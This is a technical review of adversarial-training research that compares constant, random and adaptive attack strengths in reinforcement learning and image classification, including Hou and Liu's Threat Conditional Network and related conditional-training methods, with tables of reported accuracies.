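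Descending the loss at the margin differs slightly from maximising the average margin, because it omits the division by G′ and so weights images differently. It also uses the strongest attacks on the images that are already safest. Sun and colleagues criticised a similar bias in randomised smoothing, where gains on easy inputs hid failures on hard ones. Balaji and colleagues' method achieved higher clean accuracy, which shows that it helped some hard images at strength zero, but those images may still have small margins.

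### Constant, random and adaptive strengths in reinforcement learning

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) compared an adaptive search for the strength with constant and uniformly random strengths. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, acts and receives a reward. It learns to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting slightly less.

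An excessive attack can make the task impossible here, just as it can turn an image of a bird into one of a deer. Schott and colleagues give the example of an agent on a narrow bridge. An attack that hides nearly everything the agent observes makes it fall, however well it has trained, though it could recover from the same attack on open ground. If the agent must cross the bridge to reach the goal, it then gets no reward to learn from.

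Their rule limits the attack by the return that remains possible:

$$Q_\varepsilon(s,a)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)$$

Each Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. Q<sub>clean</sub> assumes no attack, Q<sub>worst</sub> the strongest permitted attack, and Q<sub>ε</sub> the chosen one. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the minimum fraction of the gap between Q<sub>worst</sub> and Q<sub>clean</sub> that the agent must still be able to earn on top of Q<sub>worst</sub>. If the agent could earn 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest, α = 0.6 requires an attack under which it can still earn at least 68.

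The rule trades normal performance against worst-case performance. Suppose a short route earns 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, while a safer route earns 90 and 40. If the attack lowers each return exactly to its limit, the routes are worth 68 and 70 with α = 0.6, so the agent should take the safer one. With α = 0.8, they are worth 84 and 80, so the agent should take the short one.

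At the limit, the values thus match an average with weight α on strength zero and 1 − α on the maximum. However, each Q is the value for an agent that has adapted to its own condition, while an average over strengths uses the same agent at every strength. Schott and colleagues also prove that if the strongest attack reduces every action to the same minimum value, the rule leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so the agent has no reason to prefer safer routes.

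They illustrated the rule in a small grid world where the attacker interferes with the agent's movements. Under standard robust planning, which prepares for the worst case at every step, the agent was so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With α = 0.3, the agent reached the goal.

### How the adaptive attack works in practice

Their neural network experiments used one environment, HalfCheetah-v5, in which a simulated two-legged runner earns reward for moving forward. The attacker alters the agent's observations by up to ε in the L2 norm, so the strengths aren't comparable with multiples of 1/255. The main attack takes one gradient step in the direction that most lowers the return predicted for the agent's action.

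The rule uses ideal returns, which nobody can compute for such an environment. Schott and colleagues estimate them for a copy of the agent that lags slightly behind in training, using a network that predicts the return at any strength. At every step, their method checks 40 strengths, from 0.3 down to about 0.000004, and picks the largest that satisfies the rule.

The attack draws its strength from an exponential distribution that puts 99% of its weight below the chosen value, and clips the draw at 0.5. The draw is random partly because the predicting network needs examples from the whole range. This adaptive method is therefore also a form of sampled-strength training, with a distribution that depends on the state.

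Most draws are weak. The mean of the exponential distribution is 22% of the chosen strength, and the median is 15%. Even when the chosen strength is at its maximum of 0.3, half the draws are below about 0.045 and the average is about 0.065, compared with 0.15 for a uniform distribution from 0 to 0.3.

### What the comparison found

Schott and colleagues first trained an agent without attacks for 20 million steps, then continued for 30 million steps with attacks of constant, uniformly random or adaptive strength. They used three random seeds per setting and tested the agents at strengths of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. Each test covered 20 episodes, and the curves average the last five checkpoints.

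Agents trained at a constant strength did well at that strength but poorly against much weaker or stronger attacks. Agents trained at uniformly drawn strengths got good returns over a wider range. The adaptive agent with α = 0.6 got higher returns than the uniformly trained agents at every tested strength, including zero. Values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 all worked well. The paper plots the returns as curves but doesn't quantify the differences, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

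Schott and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other attacks, one that adds a perturbation in a random direction and one that pushes the agent's action towards a random nearby target. Across all three attacks, the adaptive agent was among the best in most tests. Agents with simpler training slightly outperformed it at some strengths, but did worse without an attack or under stronger attacks. Training at a constant strength may therefore be just as good for a developer who knows the attack strength in advance.

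Schott and colleagues also tuned three values for the adaptive method (α and two maximum strengths), but only the strength or its maximum for the simpler methods. They used three seeds and one environment, so some of the adaptive method's lead could come from picking the best of more combinations.

The search added no steps in the simulator, but it required two extra networks to predict returns, lagging copies of these networks and of the agent, and 40 predictions at every step. For images, CAT shows that a search doesn't have to use more attacks than random sampling. The risk with CAT is that it weakens attacks in response to the network's own mistakes.

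In the reinforcement-learning comparison, the adaptive agent differed from the uniformly trained ones in two ways: its attack strength depended on the state, and most of its attacks were much weaker. The comparison lacks an agent trained on strengths drawn from the same exponential distribution in every state. If that agent did as well as the adaptive one, the search would have contributed nothing, and a better strength distribution would achieve the same result without the extra networks.

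## Sampling strengths with and without telling the network the strength, 2026

A network trained at random strengths normally uses the same parameters to defend against weak and strong attacks. In September 2026, Hou and Liu compared such a network with their Threat Conditional Network (TCN), which also takes the strength as an input.

### Random strengths alone

Hou and Liu's baseline is ordinary PGD training with perturbation strengths drawn uniformly. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, its accuracy averaged 71.23% over clean images and attacks at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Among models trained at a single strength, the best was trained at 4/255 and averaged 70.62%, while the one trained at 8/255 averaged 69.79%.

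Averaged over all five strengths, the baseline beat the 4/255 specialist by 0.6 points, which is small enough to be chance. Nearly all of this gain came from the strongest attack, 8/255, where the baseline was 2.6 points better. At the other four strengths it was only 0.1 points better on average. Compared with the 8/255 specialist, the baseline was 2.8 points better on average at the four lower strengths but 3.9 points worse at 8/255 (39.21% against 43.10%). Sampling alone therefore produced a compromise between the two specialists.

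In another of their comparisons, which covers seven evenly spaced strengths from 0 to 0.3, sampling alone didn't improve the average. These strengths probably use a different pixel scale, because an ordinarily trained network still classified half the images correctly at 0.05, which would be almost 13/255 on a 0-to-1 scale. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the averages were calculated for this report.

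| Attack strength | Trained at uniform strengths | Trained at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4 | 79.1 |
| 0.05 | 75.2 | 70.4 |
| 0.1 | 63.2 | 60.0 |
| 0.15 | 47.8 | 48.5 |
| 0.2 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| 0.25 | 16.3 | 23.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 12.2 |
| Average | 46.0 | 47.2 |

Uniform sampling was better up to 0.1 and worse from 0.15 onwards. The comparison didn't include a specialist from the middle of the range, which might have had a higher average than either.

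### How the network uses the strength

The TCN adds a small network to an ordinary image classifier, called the backbone. The small network adjusts the backbone's internal values in four steps to suit the perturbation strength ε.

1. Encode the strength. Replace the single number ε with many pairs cos(2πbε) and sin(2πbε), each with its own randomly chosen frequency b. These are called Fourier features.
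2. Compute the adjustments. The small network turns the Fourier features into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for every channel. A channel is one of the grids of values that a convolutional layer produces, each responding to a particular pattern in the image.
3. Apply them. If h is the backbone's output at some layer, the next layer receives

$$\big(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon)\big)\odot h+B(\varepsilon)$$

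   where ⊙ multiplies each channel by its own scale.

4. Classify the image with the rest of the backbone, whose weights are the same at every strength.

For example, a channel value of 2 with a scale of 0.03 and a shift of −0.1 becomes 1.96. If the scale and shift are both zero, the layer's output doesn't change. This adjustment is called feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM).

The Fourier features make different strengths easier to tell apart. A frequency that completes one cycle every 16/255 turns strengths 0, 4/255 and 8/255 into the pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Lower frequencies keep neighbouring strengths close together, so the adjustments can also change gradually.

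Hou and Liu tested two simpler encodings of ε on the scale from 0 to 0.3. Accuracy at 0.3 was 3.5% when the network received ε as a plain number, about the same as for uniform sampling without the strength as an input. It was 5.8% with a separate learned code for each strength. Both were well below the 12.2% of the specialist trained at 0.3. The Fourier version did best overall, with 25.8% at 0.25 compared with the specialist's 23.8%.

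As ε rises from 0 to 8/255, the scale falls in all 16 layers that Hou and Liu list. In the second layer, for example, it goes from 0.025 to −0.011. Hou and Liu interpret the decrease as the network damping features that an attack could disturb. These changes are small, but each value summarises a whole layer, so some channels may change much more. The shifts may also matter, but Hou and Liu don't separate their effect from that of the scale.

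The additions increase the number of parameters by 4.6%, from 11.17 million to 11.69 million, and the arithmetic needed to classify an image by 0.09%.

### Extra weight on clean images

Training for the TCN samples from the five test strengths, and the setting M, introduced earlier, determines how often it samples zero. For each value of M, the next table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for clean images, under PGD at 8/255, and averaged over the five strengths. The strength given to the network always matched the strength of the attack.

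| M | Share of clean images | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 92.08 / 43.45 / 73.8 | 94.19 / 48.27 / 76.7 |
| 2 | 33% | 92.77 / 44.85 / 74.4 | 94.56 / 46.63 / 76.2 |
| 3 | 43% | 93.85 / 45.16 / 74.7 | 94.35 / 45.36 / 75.2 |
| 4 | 50% | 93.62 / 44.23 / 74.3 | 94.91 / 43.71 / 74.7 |

Hou and Liu conclude that a moderate preference for clean images gives the best balance. That holds for ResNet-18, where M = 3 gives the highest clean accuracy and the highest accuracy at 8/255. But WideResNet has its best average at M = 1, with no preference for clean images, and raising M from 1 to 4 lowers its accuracy at 8/255 by 4.6 points while raising its clean accuracy by 0.7. On CIFAR-100, the same change raises ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 64.49% to 68.68%, while its accuracy at 8/255 stays about 18%.

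The paper's main ResNet-18 results use M = 3, the best of the four settings. M = 3 scores about 0.8 points higher than M = 1, so the choice of M accounts for only part of the TCN's lead over the baseline.

Clean images also reduce the computation needed for training. With 10-step PGD and M = 3, an image takes 6.7 forward-backward passes on average, compared with 11 for a specialist trained on attacks.

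### How much the strength input adds

The strength given to the network as input can differ from the attack's actual strength. Hou and Liu tested the ResNet-18 TCN first with this input fixed while they varied the attack, and then with the input always equal to the attack's strength. The accuracies, in percent, are again for PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Strength given to the network | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
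|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 93.85 | 86.60 | 74.50 | 44.93 | 11.68 | 62.31 |
| Always 1/255 | 92.86 | 87.46 | 79.48 | 58.06 | 22.16 | 68.00 |
| Always 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 | 73.14 |
| The attack's strength | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 | 74.66 |

Entering the attack's true strength raises average accuracy by only 1.5 points over always entering 8/255. The gain is 6.4 points on clean images and 3.7 at 1/255, but at 4/255 entering the true strength lowers accuracy by 3.4 points. Similarly, specialists often did better when trained at a strength above the attack's.

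The advantage disappears when the strengths are weighted by the spacing between them, with an average of 68.1% for the correct input and 68.3% for an input of 8/255 throughout. Based on these five points, knowing the strength of each attack would not improve a developer's average over the whole range from 0 to 8/255.

With its strength input fixed at 8/255, the TCN is effectively an ordinary network, because a developer could compute the scales and shifts once, store them and discard the small network that produced them. This version still averages 1.9 points more than the baseline trained on random strengths, and it beats the 8/255 specialist at all five test strengths. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore requires no information about the attack at test time.

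Training with the strength as an input may help because the network no longer has to treat an image attacked at 8/255 like a clean one. The shared weights still learn from both, but the scales and shifts reduce some of the conflict between them. The comparison with M = 1 supports this explanation. The TCN's average with the correct input was 2.6 points higher than the baseline's, and the two runs had the same strength distribution if the baseline drew from the same five strengths. The TCN also had 4.6% more parameters, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

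Hou and Liu's specialists may have overfit, which could also make the TCN look better than it is. Sridhar and colleagues' early-stopped 8/255 specialist was more accurate than the TCN at that strength, 48.77% against 45.16%, although the two groups' training set-ups differ.

### Five strengths and the space between them

In their main experiments, Hou and Liu train and test the TCN at five strengths, though they describe it as adapting across an "infinite continuum of threat levels". To test it between these strengths, they also attacked the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 3, 5, 6 and 7/255. The next table compares its accuracy at 5, 6 and 7/255 with that of the 8/255 specialist, the most accurate of the five specialists at those strengths.

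| Network | 5/255 | 6/255 | 7/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | 64.04 | 57.63 | 51.35 |
| 8/255 specialist | 60.05 | 54.47 | 48.70 |

They report that the TCN was also ahead at 3/255. But for every attack, they set the network's input to the next higher strength used in training. This input was 8/255 for all three columns in the table, so only the attacks were new. These attacks also fit inside the 8/255 box, so the result is close to what one would expect from the accuracies at 4/255 and 8/255 with the same input. It doesn't show how the network behaves with an input of 6/255, which the Fourier features should make possible.

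The network's outputs on clean images give some evidence that it changes gradually with the strength it is given. Hou and Liu measured how far the raw class outputs move when that strength changes from zero to another value. The distance was 17.6 for 1/255, 29.3 for 2/255, 53.4 for 4/255 and 86.3 for 8/255. The corresponding distances between the ordinarily trained specialist and the other four specialists were 52.5, 64.1, 80.7 and 98.8.

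The differences inside the networks were larger. In one early layer, the distance between the internal values at strengths 0 and 8/255 was 373 for the TCN and 889 for the specialists. Hou and Liu take this as a sign that the TCN learns a more consistent representation. However, separately trained networks can store the same pattern in different channels, so their internal values would differ even if they had trained at the same strength. A fairer comparison would include two networks trained separately at the same strength.

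### Does one network replace the specialists?

Hou and Liu claim that the TCN matches or surpasses all the specialists. Their PGD results on CIFAR-10 nearly support this. With ResNet-18, the TCN scores lower than the matching specialist only on clean images, by 1.2 points, and its average is 0.7 points higher. With WideResNet, it scores 0.8 points lower on clean images and less than 0.1 points lower at 1/255, but higher in the other three comparisons. A mixture of several robust networks with as many parameters as the five ResNet-18 specialists averaged only 67.75%.

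The results differ under AutoAttack. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent for the TCN with the correct input, the specialist that matches each attack, and the 4/255 specialist at every strength. The averages are new calculations.

| Network | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TCN | 93.85 | 84.25 | 73.92 | 54.66 | 25.28 | 66.4 |
| ResNet-18, matching specialists | 95.09 | 83.65 | 75.03 | 56.07 | 31.29 | 68.2 |
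| ResNet-18, 4/255 specialist | 88.51 | 80.64 | 74.22 | 56.07 | 26.78 | 65.2 |
| WideResNet, TCN | 94.56 | 86.36 | 76.03 | 52.76 | 24.47 | 66.8 |
| WideResNet, matching specialists | 95.37 | 85.66 | 77.53 | 63.09 | 37.51 | 71.8 |
| WideResNet, 4/255 specialist | 90.91 | 84.95 | 79.14 | 63.09 | 31.49 | 69.9 |

The ResNet-18 TCN still has a slightly higher average than any one specialist, but at 8/255 it is six points behind the matching specialist. The WideResNet TCN is 13 points behind at 8/255, and it averages three points less than a single specialist that receives no information about the attack. Hou and Liu nevertheless write that the TCN matches or beats the best specialist at every strength, under all three of their attacks and with both networks.

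Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowers the WideResNet TCN's accuracy at 8/255 by 22 points, from 46.63% to 24.47%, but the matching specialist's by less than eight. PGD therefore misses far more of the TCN's weaknesses than of the specialist's, and the averages of 73% and 74.7% from the PGD tests overstate the TCN's advantage. If PGD also misses these weaknesses when it is used for training, the TCN won't learn to resist them. Trying more PGD steps or a different loss might help to find the cause.

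On harder images, the TCN can fall far behind the specialist even without this problem. On Tiny-ImageNet with WideResNet, its accuracy at 8/255 was 21.82%, compared with 39.61% for the specialist. A developer who cares about strong attacks would lose almost half of the specialist's accuracy in that setting by using one network for all strengths.

The text experiment has a milder version of the same weakness. Hou and Liu used the threshold for TextFooler's word replacements as the strength they gave the BERT news classifier. The table compares this classifier with the best fixed-threshold model, trained at 0.9.

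| Classifier | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | 94.1 | 86.0 | 53.1 | 31.5 | 20.4 | 19.8 | 50.8 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 93.1 | 83.9 | 50.2 | 33.9 | 23.5 | 23.3 | 51.3 |

The TCN is better at the three lower thresholds and worse at the three higher ones. It is the best classifier only at 0.3. Hou and Liu say it performs better overall, but the fixed-threshold model has a higher average and doesn't need the threshold as an input.

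### Conditioning on a loss weight

The idea of adjusting one robust network through an extra input is older. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, kept the strength fixed at 8/255 and varied how much the attacked images count in the loss:

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{attacked}}$$

The network receives λ as an input, just as the TCN receives ε. In terms of the integrated objective, each λ corresponds to a distribution over strengths with weight 1 − λ on zero and λ on 8/255. The TCN instead learns a separate response to each single strength.

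*Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also uses a fixed mixture of this kind to train networks whose weights follow a probability distribution. The paper tries two continuous distributions for ε as well, but the network doesn't receive the strength as an input.

Wang and colleagues draw λ for each image from the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and use FiLM to adjust the network after every batch normalisation layer. Their first version didn't work well, and the λ input had almost no effect. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, robust accuracy stayed at about 62% for every λ from 0.1 to 1, and clean accuracy remained below 94%.

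They traced the problem to batch normalisation. In separately trained networks, the means and variances for λ = 0 were far from those for every other value, even λ = 0.1, while the rest largely overlapped. They therefore gave the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for λ = 0 and one for all other values. On SVHN, changing λ could then move a single network from 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy. These results were close to those of networks trained separately for each λ, and sometimes better.

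Wang and colleagues also tested values of λ not used in training, such as 0.15 and 0.7, and the network again did about as well as separately trained networks. Unlike Hou and Liu's test between strengths, this one used new inputs. The result is surprising because they encode each λ as a random vector nearly at right angles to the others. The code for 0.15 therefore needn't resemble those for 0.1 and 0.2, so it isn't clear how the network could treat 0.15 as a value between them.

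Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues (2022) later found the method more sensitive to the training values of λ. In *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off*, they trained it on CIFAR-10 with different sets of values, and clean accuracy varied by up to 11.03 points and robust accuracy by up to 21.97. Wang and colleagues had seen almost no difference between two sets on SVHN, but their second set only added 0.6 and 0.8 to the first. The TCN's results could also depend on which strengths it trains on, but Hou and Liu's ablation changes only how often strength zero comes up.

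Kundu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. Their method trains only on λ = 0 and λ = 1. Half of each batch is clean and half is attacked. For the attacked half, the method adds random noise to the network's weights and learns the size of the noise for each layer. After training, a user can scale the noise up or down. With ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.83% and robust accuracy was 22.52% at the clean setting, compared with 89.1% and 56.71% at the robust setting. The network needs 21.28 MB of memory, while the earlier method needs 31.4 MB because of its FiLM layers. The TCN's FiLM layers are proportionally far smaller, at 4.6% of the backbone.

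Other work keeps the conditional design but varies something other than perturbation strength. *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) continues to vary a loss weight at a fixed strength. *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training* (2023) handles different types of perturbation using a hypernetwork, a network that generates another network's weights.

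### Who chooses the input?

Users can choose a loss weight because it expresses their preference. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that puts more weight on robustness in surroundings where it is less confident. But the attacker sets the strength of an attack, and the defender usually doesn't know it. Hou and Liu acknowledge this and leave estimating the strength to future work, with Bayesian inference and attack detection as possible approaches.

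Giving the network too low a strength reduces accuracy much more than giving it too high a strength. In the PGD tests, the ResNet-18 TCN's accuracy on clean images is 87.44% when the strength input is 8/255, compared with 93.85% when it is zero. On images attacked at 8/255, its accuracy is 11.68% when the input is zero, compared with 45.16% when it is 8/255. If every image is either clean or attacked at 8/255 and the defender can't tell which, an input of zero gives more correct answers than an input of 8/255 only if fewer than about 16% of the images are attacked.

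A detector could choose which strength to give the network for each image. If it recognised 80% of attacked images, raised a false alarm on 10% of clean ones, and made errors unrelated to the classifier's, clean accuracy would be 93.2% and accuracy at 8/255 would be 38.5%. These are 5.8 points higher and 6.7 points lower, respectively, than when the network is always given 8/255, so the detector would raise overall accuracy as long as attacks made up less than about 46% of the images.

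An attacker who knows about the detector would try to find a perturbation that evades it and also makes the classifier fail with its strength input at zero, where the classifier is weakest. Keeping the strength input at 8/255 removes that opportunity but lowers clean accuracy by 6.4 points.
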